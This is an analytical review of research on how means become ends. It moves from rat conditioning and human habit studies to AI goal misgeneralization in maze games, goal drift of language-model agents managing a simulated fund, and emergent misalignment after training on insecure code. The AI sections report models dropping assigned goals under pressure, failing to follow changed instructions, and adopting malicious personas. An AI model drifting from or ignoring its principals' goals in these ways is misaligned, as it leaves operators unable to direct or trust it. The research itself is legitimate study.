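In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation* (2005), Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues showed rats a visual cue, such as a light, and then gave them sugar water without requiring them to do anything for it. They then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, so that the rats came to dislike it. When the rats later had access to a new lever that turned on the cue but never produced sugar water, they still pressed it.

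Pressing the lever couldn't have been an old habit, because the rats had never done it before. It was also a poor way to get sugar, which they no longer wanted. *The amygdala*, a review of research on that part of the brain, explains that experiments of this type normally include a second lever that does nothing. If the rats were just restless, they should press both levers equally.

Psychologists call a cue that an animal will work for in this way a conditioned reinforcer. Many earlier experiments had shown that rats will press a lever for a light that used to precede food, but those rats might have expected the food to follow. Rigoli thinks devaluing the sugar was the decisive addition. He concludes that the light had become valuable in itself, which would make it an acquired end.

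Rigoli also cites a 2008 study by K. A. Burke and colleagues, who damaged the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, a brain area just above the eyes. He takes their results to mean that this area helps a rat seek a cue as a way to get a particular food, but isn't needed when the rat seeks the cue for itself. If rats wanted the cue only as a way to get food, it would be odd for the damage to affect one kind of seeking and spare the other.

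The most obvious remaining objection is that Parkinson and colleagues used lithium chloride, so Eder and Dignath's doubt about incomplete devaluation applies here too. If the rats still liked the sugar slightly, they might have pressed in the hope of getting some. It would help to know whether the rats that pressed most also still drank the most sugar when it was offered. If they did, the light might have been only a means.

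Rats may also find a light mildly interesting whatever it has been paired with. Comparison with a lever that does nothing can't rule this out, because that lever doesn't switch on a light. A better comparison would be with rats that had seen the light and drunk the sugar at unrelated times. If rats trained on light followed by sugar pressed more than this second group, curiosity couldn't explain the difference.

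A subtler possibility is that the light trained a new habit. A reward can make an animal more likely to repeat an action even if the animal doesn't have the reward in mind when it acts. The rat would then press because it is standing in front of the lever, not because it wants the light. To rule this out, an experimenter could devalue the light, for instance by pairing it with a mild shock while the lever is absent. A rat that pressed for the light should then press less, even before it finds out what the lever now does.

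### How the light keeps its value, and how it loses it

Rigoli's explanation is that the rat stores a value for the light separately from its knowledge that sugar follows. He illustrates this with a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972. Each time the light appears, its stored value V moves a little towards R, the worth of whatever innate reward comes next:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

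The number α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose sugar is worth 1, the light starts at 0 and α is 0.2. After ten pairings, the light is worth about 0.89. Pairing the sugar with lithium chloride doesn't change the light's value, because the rule updates that value only when the light appears, and the light is absent during these pairings. The rat therefore reaches the new lever disliking the sugar but still valuing the light at about 0.89.

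The same rule predicts that this value will not last. Each time the light appears and no reward follows, V falls by a fifth, so after ten such trials it is below 0.1. Real animals also gradually stop working for a cue that no longer comes with any innate reward, which psychologists call extinction.

The light seems to qualify as an end for as long as the rat wants it. A critic could say that the rat never acquired an end, because the stored value only records what the light used to lead to and is slow to update. But the rat still works for the light after learning that the sugar is bad, whereas the runner with an out-of-date belief would stop if his doctor convinced him.

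Rigoli considers a related objection, that a stored value of this kind cannot by definition be part of a reward function. He replies that anyone who thinks a reward function can be learned must leave room for something like it. This seems fair, but it means that the dispute is partly about words. How long the new want lasts matters more for value drift. Mill's miser is supposed to love money for life, so a liking for a light would be a poor model of that love if it faded after a few dozen unrewarded flashes.

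Extinction may not fully erase the value. After an animal stops responding to a cue in one chamber, the response often returns in a different chamber, and sometimes in the same chamber after some time. Rigoli suggests that acquired ends might return in the same way, but researchers have not yet tested this properly.

Cues further removed from the original reward might also be more durable. In an experiment by Rescorla, animals learned that a visual cue preceded food, and then that a tone preceded the visual cue. They never received food straight after the tone. When Rescorla devalued the food, they stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli infers that the visual cue was partly a sign of food, whereas the tone had a value of its own.

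If he is right, long chains of association are a likely source of ends that outlive their original purpose. Money would be a good example, because it is often several steps away from anything a person innately wants. But Rescorla measured the animals' conditioned responses to the tone, which may not show whether they want to hear it. The proper test would be to devalue the food and then offer the animals a new lever that produces only the tone, but nobody has done this yet.

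B. F. Skinner explained money differently. He thought a cue becomes especially valuable if it has been paired with several kinds of reward, such as food and water, and he counted money and good marks at school among such cues. Rigoli says experiments have given this idea modest support at best. He also admits that research on conditioned reinforcement has dealt with concrete things like lights and sounds, and that nobody knows whether the same process could turn an abstract ideal like generosity or respect for tradition into an end.

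### Children and the plastic disc

The other way of acquiring ends in Rigoli's account is imitation. It is difficult to show that someone has acquired an end this way, because people have many other reasons to copy each other. In an experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, children watched an adult attack a doll and later attacked one too, although the adult had not been rewarded. The children may have decided that hurting the doll was worth doing for its own sake. They may also have copied the movements automatically or wanted to feel close to the adult, though Rigoli doubts that social motives explain why children imitate when alone.

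His best evidence comes from a 2008 study of children aged three to five by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek. The children first did a task in which each correct answer earned them a plastic disc. The discs didn't affect their performance, so the children apparently didn't care about them yet. They then watched other children receive discs, without being able to see what those children were doing to earn them. When they next did a task for discs, their performance improved.

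The plastic disc in Greer and Singer-Dudek's experiment never paid anything, so their design avoids a problem in some similar experiments with adults. In a study by Najar and colleagues, for example, people chose repeatedly between two symbols that paid money with different probabilities, and watching someone else choose influenced their choices. They may have come to value the symbol that the other person picked, or they may have concluded that it paid better, in which case they had only learned about a means.

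Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end for the children, because they had never experienced it together with any other reward. That conclusion is too strong, since the children could have had beliefs about the disc beyond their own experience. A child who sees an adult handing out discs to other children might reasonably suspect that they can be exchanged for something later. She might also want one to avoid being left out, in which case the disc is a means to belonging. The study would have been more convincing if the children had known that they would have to return every disc for nothing, and had worked where no other child could see how many they had earned.

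One experiment with adults seems to count against Rigoli's idea. Henk Aarts and colleagues had people read about a person who was trying to earn money, then gave them a chance to pursue money themselves. The story increased the efforts of people who already cared about money and had no effect on the others. If people readily adopted one another's ends, the story should also have affected those who didn't already care about money. But one short story is a weak influence compared with years among people who all want the same thing.

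### People who stop when they should

If people formed habits as easily as Adams's rats, habit could plausibly explain almost anything they do for a long time. For some years, the evidence that they do so rested on one experiment. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and the rest for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. Those trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those trained for three days kept pressing for it.

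De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by long training and failed each time. Two of their experiments repeated Tricomi's task, one used a task designed to catch slips of action, and two trained people to avoid something unpleasant. In one of the avoidance experiments, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to prevent electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 2 practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students it was safe. Continuing to press the pedal for that wrist would suggest a habit, but the students with more practice did so no more than the others.

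Small samples are unlikely to explain these failures, because de Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 people in each group, compared with 15 or 16 in Tricomi's. In two later attempts to repeat the snack experiment, other teams also found that the length of training made no difference, but most people in both groups kept pressing for the snack they were tired of. The teams concluded that one day of training on the task is enough to create a habit.

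Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of those people still wanted the snack. During the test, nobody had to eat what they earned, so they could have been saving it for later. Some might have stopped eating before they were full because they feared looking greedy. Others might have pressed out of boredom, or because they thought the point of the experiment was to score high.

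To avoid these problems, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. In their experiment, 107 students pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each of which added the same amount to a cash payment. Fifty-five students trained for one day, and fifty-two trained for three days and practiced six times as much. The students then read a message saying that one of the two treasures would now reduce their money. No treasures appeared in the test that followed.

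Students trained for one day and those trained for three both pressed far less for the treasure that had become a loss. The length of training had no detectable effect on how well they adjusted, though the statistical evidence that it had no effect at all was weak. The researchers also sorted the students by how far they had adjusted, and found 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less. The strong adjusters made up 31 of the 55 students with one day of training and 40 of the 52 with three. Their proportion was therefore higher after longer training, when it should have been lower if long training had created habits.

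Before the test, the students had also rated how pleasant they found each treasure. Those who still rated the losing treasure relatively highly tended to keep pressing for it. How much students adjusted correlated with how effective the devaluation had been, as measured by these ratings (0.32). When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two earlier snack experiments, they found that adjustment also correlated with changes in how pleasant people found the snacks (about 0.20 and 0.28). Changes in hunger made no clear difference.

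These correlations are modest, so incomplete devaluation probably explains only part of why people differed. A student who was paying little attention might have given careless ratings and then adjusted poorly, whether or not she still wanted the treasure. The study also had no comparison group that ate snacks, and a warning about losing money may make people think about what they are doing more than a full stomach does. The method of sorting people was also flawed. Some students counted as insensitive even though they never pressed for the losing treasure during the test, because they had pressed so little beforehand that they could hardly cut down. Still, the results make it risky to call someone's behaviour habitual without checking whether they still want the outcome.

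There is still evidence that people form habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, in which people learned to respond to four symbols, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the symbols. People with more practice gave the old response by mistake more often, but only when they had to answer quickly, because with more time they could stop themselves.

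An experimenter looking for habits therefore needs to hurry people, while one looking for acquired ends should give them time. A person who has plenty of time, knows what her action now leads to and still carries on is less likely than one of Adams's rats to be acting from habit, but more likely to have a reason the experimenter hasn't thought of. In an experiment by Eder and Dignath, people worked for two lemonades, one of which was then made to taste foul. When people had to drink their earnings straight after each round, a symbol that had been paired with the spoiled lemonade no longer made them work harder for it. When they could take the bottles home instead, the symbol lost its effect at first but regained it in the second round.

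To show that someone has acquired a new end, an experimenter would have to exclude all the other readings for the same individual, which would take several tests:

| Reading of the persistent behaviour | Test | Result that would exclude this reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An old habit | Offer a new action that produces the same thing | The agent learns the new action |
| The outcome is still partly wanted | Offer each individual the outcome directly | The agent refuses it but carries on |
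| Out-of-date information about the outcome | Let the agent experience the spoiled outcome in the place and condition of the test | The agent carries on afterwards |
| The cue is a means to the original reward | Devalue the reward, then offer a new action that produces only the cue | The agent works for the cue |
| The outcome has some other use, such as saving it or impressing others | Remove those uses and make sure the agent knows | The agent carries on |
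| Ordinary curiosity about the cue | Compare with agents that met the cue and the reward separately | The agent works harder for the cue than they do |
| A new habit that the cue has trained | Make the cue itself unpleasant while the action is unavailable | The agent works less for the cue |
| An acquired end | Offer only the cue, with the other readings excluded | The agent doesn't work for it |

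## Artificial agents trained where a means was scarce

Unlike a laboratory rat, which has appetites that no experimenter chose, a program that learns from scratch starts with none, and its designers decide exactly what to reward. They can reward only an end, let the program discover a means to it, and then move the program to an environment where more of the means is useless. If it still pursues the means, that pursuit must have come from its training, even though the means itself was never rewarded.

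### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the experiment that started this line of work, first posting the results in 2021 and publishing them in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Matthew Barnett had suggested the idea in 2019. A program moves through mazes that contain keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and if it touches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The test mazes reversed this ratio, so half of the keys could open nothing.

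In the test mazes, the program made detours to collect every key before it opened the last chest, and it earned much less reward than in training. Sometimes it spent the rest of the round trying to collect the keys shown in the top right corner of the screen, where the game displays the keys the program is already carrying.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a program in new surroundings stays competent but appears to pursue a goal other than the one that earned it reward. Merely getting lost or bumping into walls would be a failure of capability instead. The reward function was not at fault here, because the program in the maze never earned anything for a key. The ladder climber that Marklund and colleagues describe, by contrast, was rewarded for the means. A program in the game *Private Eye* that paced beneath a suspect's window instead of jumping up to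 catch him seems to have been as well.

Training could not correct key hoarding because hoarding made no difference to the number of chests opened when keys were scarce. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, a program whose only goal is to open chests needs all three keys to open three chests, the most it can. A hoarder, which has collecting keys as a further goal, also collects three keys and opens three chests, though perhaps in a different order. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, the first program needs only three keys, while the hoarder tries to collect all ten.

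Training selects against a program that pursues only keys, since it would open chests only by accident. It selects much less strongly against a program that pursues both keys and chests. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as such a mixture, in which the agent collects as many keys as possible and sometimes visits a chest. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because the agent succeeds more often if collecting a key counts as a success. The goal also doesn't require the agent to count. Where keys are scarce, nearly every key leads to an open chest, so heading for the nearest key is a good rule.

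### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game on a 13 by 13 grid, where a mouse has 128 steps to collect keys and open chests. Their levels use the same numbers of keys and chests as the example. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the true goal and a proxy that also rewards keys call for nearly the same behaviour, although the proxy favours picking up keys slightly too early. Most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are distinguishing environments, in which the two goals call for different behaviour. A round ends once the mouse has opened every chest it can, so a mouse that values keys has a reason to collect them all before opening the last chest.

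How much reward an agent loses by hoarding depends on the time limit. Reward in this game shrinks by 0.1% for each step of delay, so an agent that opens a chest 50 steps late loses only about 5% of the chest's value, but it loses all of that value if time runs out first.

In ordinary training, the mouse plays levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and the mouse kept over-collecting keys until the share reached about 10%. That is high compared with a result from Langosco and colleagues in a different game, where a program learned to run to the end of the level instead of to a coin. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels largely corrected this.

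A trainer can instead choose levels by regret, the gap between the best possible result on a level and the mouse's current result. Suppose a hoarding mouse opens three chests, the most possible, when keys are scarce, but only one of a possible three when keys are plentiful. Its regret is 0 on the first kind of level and 2 on the second. The trainer therefore ranks all the levels with plentiful keys first, however rare they are.

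The training program keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly tries new ones, keeps those with the highest regret, and trains the mouse on them. A more advanced version also makes slightly altered copies of its stored levels, such as by moving a wall. With the exact regret, this version prevented over-collecting even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But calculating the exact regret required comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each level, which is feasible only in a very simple world.

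Without the exact figure, the trainer estimated the best possible result on a level from the best the mouse had achieved there. The advanced version then did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests, though regret-based training still usually helped in two simpler games about cheese. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the mouse seldom opens many of them by luck. If it opens one of three chests and has never opened more, its estimated regret is zero when its true regret is two, and the estimate gives no reason to pick that level again.

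The same difficulty could face any learner that judges its behaviour by its own record. A person who has always saved money, and never found out what else it could do for him, has no evidence that he is missing anything. He may have access to the distinguishing environment, but he won't learn from it unless he sometimes acts differently there.

### A key with no door

A language model has a different training history. It has learned from an enormous amount of text, in which keys usually open something. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, a grid made of text symbols and asked it to reach a goal square in as few moves as possible, choosing one move at a time. The experiment involved no training, so any attraction to keys must have come from the model's earlier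 training or from the instructions.

In one grid, the model needed a key to open a locked door that blocked the way. Another grid had a key but no door. A third had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and a control grid had the same routes without the key. The team ran about 100 attempts on each grid.

| Grid | Attempts that reached the goal | Average share of moves that were optimal | Attempts that picked up the key |
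| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key and locked door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key, no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two equal routes, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two equal routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

With no door to open, the model left the key alone in 83% of attempts. When it made a mistake in that grid, 75% of its wrong moves brought it closer to the key. This is weaker evidence of a pull toward the key than it seems, because on open ground about half of all moves bring an agent closer to any given object. Wrong moves also tend to lead away from the goal, so if the key and the goal were on opposite sides of the model, most wrong moves would approach the key whatever their cause. Running the same grid without the key would have shown how many wrong moves lead toward that square anyway.

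The grid with two routes was also run without the key as a control, but the comparison is incomplete. If the model were otherwise indifferent between the routes, picking up the key in 67.3% of attempts would be well above chance. However, it might have preferred that side of the grid for some other reason, and Arghal and colleagues don't report how often it took the same route when the key was absent. They do report that paths with and without the key overlapped by only about 66% on average, but the model's choices are partly random, so two attempts at the same grid would also differ. The key seems to have made the model slightly less likely to reach the goal, though the difference of about four attempts in a hundred could easily be chance.

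Even if the key did attract the model, taking it on one of two equally short routes did not lengthen its path. Behaviour shows that an agent values something as an end only when the agent gives something up for it, so the grid without a door is the more informative of the two grids. In that grid, the model usually ignored the key.

The instructions may also have encouraged it. They explained how keys and doors work and included a note, marked "Important", that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. A model that did not fully process the grid might have fetched the key in case it was needed, which would make the key a means. Arghal and colleagues suggest that associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, sometimes competed with the goal in the instructions.

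### Whether the agents value keys

The case for saying so is much stronger for the programs trained in mazes than for the language model. The maze programs gave up reward to get keys, and they reached the keys in mazes they had never seen, so a simple reflex such as "turn towards a key" is not enough to explain their behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal way to separate goals from reflexes. They test whether a program's path is better predicted by assuming that it is heading for a destination or that it only reacts to what is directly in front of it. In a simple grid, this gave a probability above 0.999 that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for the path of a program that had memorised one route and got lost. However, they constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds. A program that pursued keys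 only as a means would also count as goal-directed, because it too heads for a destination.

The program chased the keys in the corner of the screen even though it already had them, which counts against the idea that it wanted to *have* keys. It may have learned to approach anything that looks like a key, much as some rats become attracted to a lever that signals food.

Suau and colleagues offer another explanation in *Bad Habits* (2023). A program mostly encounters situations that its own behaviour leads to, so it can learn rules that hold only in those situations. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes these habits as shortcuts that work only along the paths an agent typically follows. A program trained where chests were plentiful would soon use each key it found and would rarely carry many at once, so it would have little chance to learn that a fifth key is useless when one chest is left.

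The hoarding mice, trained where keys were scarce, may simply have learned a way of playing that suited that mixture of keys and chests, without acquiring hoarding as an end. One of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results fits this reading well. Mice trained only where keys were plentiful did poorly where keys were scarce, and it would be odd to say that they had acquired an end that made them bad at finding scarce keys. They had learned a way of playing that suited plentiful keys.

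It is also unclear where in such a program an end would be. Langosco and colleagues' programs had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. The second part should rate a key highly even if the key is only a means, because having the key leads to reward. In the coin game, the estimates were highest just beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been in training. But when the team made the wall passable, the part that chose moves took the agent straight through it all 114 times. One could therefore describe the program's end as reaching the wall or as going right, depending on which part one examined.

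The programs had also stopped learning before the test. Their inputs showed that keys now outnumbered chests, but they could not learn the consequences. Similarly, Balleine's sated rats stopped pressing the lever only after they had tried the food again. If an experimenter let a hoarding program learn from reward in the new mazes and it stopped hoarding, the result would be ambiguous, because training can change every part of the program at once. The program might have corrected its estimate of what keys lead to, or it might have lost collecting keys as a terminal goal.

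Further training doesn't always remove an old attraction. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded programs for reaching an object of one shape and colour, such as a black diamond, and then trained most of them again with a different object. Afterwards, the programs still favoured features of the first object. But that object was absent from the second set of mazes, so the programs never learned that reaching it no longer earned a reward. The attraction survived for the same reason that a light paired with sugar keeps its value for a rat when the experimenter spoils the sugar in the light's absence.

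Brown and Young's method of measuring preferences would still be useful for studying keys. They put two objects in a maze, recorded which one the program reached first in each of 100 attempts, and repeated this for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They then gave each object a single score and predicted choices from the difference between scores. This correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.7% of the pairs they had not used to calculate the scores. An experimenter could run the same test on a hoarding program with keys, chests and unfamiliar objects at various distances. If one score for keys predicted how far the program would travel for them in new mazes, "it values keys" would at least be a useful description. It would not prove that keys were an end, since a reflex can also be stronger for some objects than for others, and a program can value a means consistently.

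A language model is a better subject for a decisive test, because an experimenter can give it new information without retraining it. The instructions could state that there is no door, that the key opens nothing and that nobody wants it collected. The experimenter could then ask the model what the key is for, which would expose any misunderstanding. The experimenter would compare grids with a key, a stone or nothing in the same square, and vary how many extra moves it takes to reach that square. In some grids, the letter K would mark the stone and another letter would mark the key.

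If the model ignored the key once it had this information, it had pursued the key as a means or through a misunderstanding. If it went for the stone just as often, objects of any kind distracted it. If it went to the stone when the letter K marked it, it had learned to respond to the letter. An acquired end would be the best explanation only if the model kept making extra moves to reach keys, whatever letter marked them, and made more of these moves for keys than for stones.

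## Language models: drift during long tasks, further training and copying between models

GPT-OSS-20B learned nothing new while it looked for the goal square in its grid. Over a longer task, a language model's behavior can change even without training, because everything earlier in the conversation affects what it writes next. Its behavior can also change when developers train it further or when it learns from text written by another model. Since 2025, researchers have found large changes in all three cases, but few appear to be changes in terminal values.

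### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. A system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation begins, set the goal as either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Every simulated quarter, the model received new prices and could buy and sell shares. It also received articles and emails that favoured the other goal, such as a pension fund's complaint about poor returns, but none that outright instructed it to change its goal.

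The researchers compared the percentage of its budget that a model put into suitable shares with the percentage it put there without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gave a drift score of 0.2. After 30 quarters, models told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and models told to make money scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Among the models told to make money, the more capable ones drifted more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

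Adding a few sentences to the system prompt, including one that called the assigned goal the model's "one and only goal", almost eliminated this drift. That suggests the original instruction had left the models uncertain how strictly to pursue the goal. A human manager who was told to make money, and then received mail from people alarmed about pollution for thirty quarters, might also conclude that her employers wanted something else.

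Arike and colleagues noticed that messages pushing a model away from its assigned goal worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. An email saying that higher profits would help pensioners worked better than one that bluntly demanded higher profits. If a model followed its assigned goal only as a means to being helpful, dropping that goal for one that seemed more helpful was a change of means.

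Another version of the task was closer to Mill's story of the miser. The model first had to make money so that it could cut emissions later, and then recognise when the fund was large enough to switch. Arike and colleagues wanted to detect early signs of "intrinsification", in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. They used the more emphatic system prompt throughout.

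Drift increased with the length of the money-making phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64, when the conversation was more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Sonnet's purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs. Models were generally more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

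Two further experiments tested possible causes of the drift. The first replaced the whole money-making phase with a single, equally long message that repeated one token. Most drift scores were much lower, so length alone could not explain the drift. The second kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of replies replaced.

These models seem to have continued the pattern set by their apparent earlier replies. This is closer to habit than to acquiring a new goal, since it is implausible that they came to value nonsense. The same tendency could explain why a model keeps making money after 32 quarters of doing so. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most correlations between the nonsense experiment and the original one were not statistically significant.

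### Taking over a drifting history

Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation and found that newer models told to maximise profit showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. These models then took over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted towards cutting emissions, and continued for ten more quarters. The score here ranged from 0, with all the money in the right shares, to 1, with all of it in the wrong ones, so a model could recover fully from a bad start.

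They also tested whether a model could switch goals. After it had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they edited its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal, without adding a message to announce the change. In a separate test, the system prompt set profit as the goal and the user immediately asked for lower emissions.

| Model | After taking over a drifting history | After the system prompt reversed its goal | When system prompt and user disagreed |
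| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Recovered | Switched | Always followed the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Drifted further | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly | Usually switched | Followed the system prompt more often than without reasoning |
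| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | Drifted to some extent | Did not switch | Mostly followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Did not switch | Followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models |

How often a model obeyed the system prompt over a conflicting user instruction was a poor predictor of its other results. Qwen3-235B was among the most obedient models, but it also adopted GPT-4o mini's drift and failed to reverse its own goal. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user, yet it switched goals readily when the system prompt changed.

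The hardest test combined a change of model with a planned change of goal. GPT-4o mini spent 32 quarters cutting emissions, then ten more in which it should have pursued profit, before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten quarters. Most of the others recognised that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable shares, but didn't sell the clean shares the fund already held.

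Some of this may be misunderstanding. Menon and colleagues read the models' output and suspected that the original system prompt left it unclear whether "budget" included money already invested. When they clarified this, GPT-5-mini, which had struggled to recover after a takeover, recovered consistently. The other models changed little.

The results also depended on the task. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, the model ranks emergency patients and must put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pressure it to put the sickest first. All the newer models that took over from GPT-4o mini in this simulation returned to the assigned goal, except Qwen3-235B and, in the version with a planned change of goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning.

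### Why losing an instruction is weak evidence

A model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, don't change during any of these tasks. In a new conversation with the same system prompt, the model starts exactly as it did before. The change lasts only as long as the conversation, so it hardly counts as value drift.

An agent can fairly be described as a model together with its conversation, much as a person includes their memories. If a company kept such an agent running for months, its drift would last for months too. That wouldn't show that its ends had changed, because the agent could still be following a pattern, misreading its instructions or trying to please whoever wrote last.

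Inherited drift is particularly hard to explain as a means becoming an end. The model that takes over has never pursued the wrong goal, so it cannot have come to value that goal for its own sake through long pursuit. It drifts because of a record of what another model did. Reversing a model's own goal is closer to the case Mill described, since Qwen3-235B had pursued profit for 15 quarters before it ignored the new instruction. But Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had noticed the change.

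A better experiment would take a model that had drifted towards clean shares and have the fund's owners tell it that they wanted only profit and that the earlier emails carried no authority. If the drift came from misunderstanding, it should then stop. The experimenter could next give the model a different job, such as booking travel, where lower emissions also cost money. A model that had come to care about the climate should favour lower emissions there too, unlike one that had only picked up a pattern of buying certain shares.

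### Training that changes what a model says

Changes in a model's parameters last from one conversation to the next. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed such changes through two stages of training that usually come after a model has learned to predict text. The first, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate example answers. The second, preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

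At many points during training, the team asked four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families the same 550 questions. The questions covered 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or took no side on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

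Fine-tuning on example answers changed the models quickly. When Llama-3-3B learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older chatbot, its probability of taking no side on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of computer-written examples, took no side about as often as before, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. These changes were in line with the training data, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat answers took no side and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, but the examples also change the opinions that models express.

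Bhatia and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that preference optimisation does little to alter the values set by fine-tuning. With one standard dataset and one method, support for action on climate change rose by 0.27, a larger change than fine-tuning on Alpaca produced in views about immigration. Most other changes were smaller.

They suggest that the standard datasets have little effect because the better and worse answers usually differ in style, not opinion. To test this, they created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With these pairs, the effect depended on the training method. When training favoured supportive answers on immigration, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO had no effect, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Even DPO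 moved the model only partway when training favoured the side it had rarely taken before.

These changes last, but it is unclear whether they are changes in values. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average stance, and a model gives up nothing by stating a stance. A model trained on WildChat may have learned a cautious manner from the older chatbot, which tended to give neutral answers. To show that a model prefers more immigration, or less, an experimenter would need a task in which the model could give up something else for that outcome.

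### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes and found that the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Other narrow training has a similar effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

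If the code had only given the models a new end, such as making software insecure, they would have had no reason to behave badly in other conversations. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, this broader misbehavior largely disappeared. Both groups of models learned to produce the same code, so the difference must have come from what the examples implied about its author, who was probably malicious if slipping security holes into a stranger's program but probably a teacher if writing them for a class.

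The models may therefore have learned what kind of character to be. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives this idea some experimental support. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity, present before the narrow training, that seem to represent the character the model is playing. Blocking these directions during training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding activity along the same directions in a model without the narrow training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects also increased broad misalignment. This fits the idea that the model is learning about a character, since someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be generally bad than someone who gives it on one.

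In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found signs that the original model influences the broad effects of narrow training. These effects were uneven, and the model's internal activity in response to a question before the training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

A harmless example shows the difference between a new character and a new terminal goal. Betley and colleagues later trained models on outdated names for birds, and the models sometimes adopted the persona of someone living in the nineteenth century. They had picked up a new self-description, and their answers followed from it, but it would be strange to say that they had acquired the goal of living in that century.

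But adopting a new self-description can also change an agent's ends. A man who comes to see himself as a villain may start to want what villains want, and a model that plays a malicious character may pursue malicious goals when it has tools to use. If the character was available before training, the change resembles a composition effect inside a single model. None of the characters the model can play has acquired a new end, but a different character now gives most of the answers.

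*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for these broad effects as still contested. It also cites evidence that misalignment scores for the same answers change substantially with the judge or threshold used, and that the usual score doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. For example, a model that gives terrible medical advice may be malicious, or training may have made it worse at medicine.

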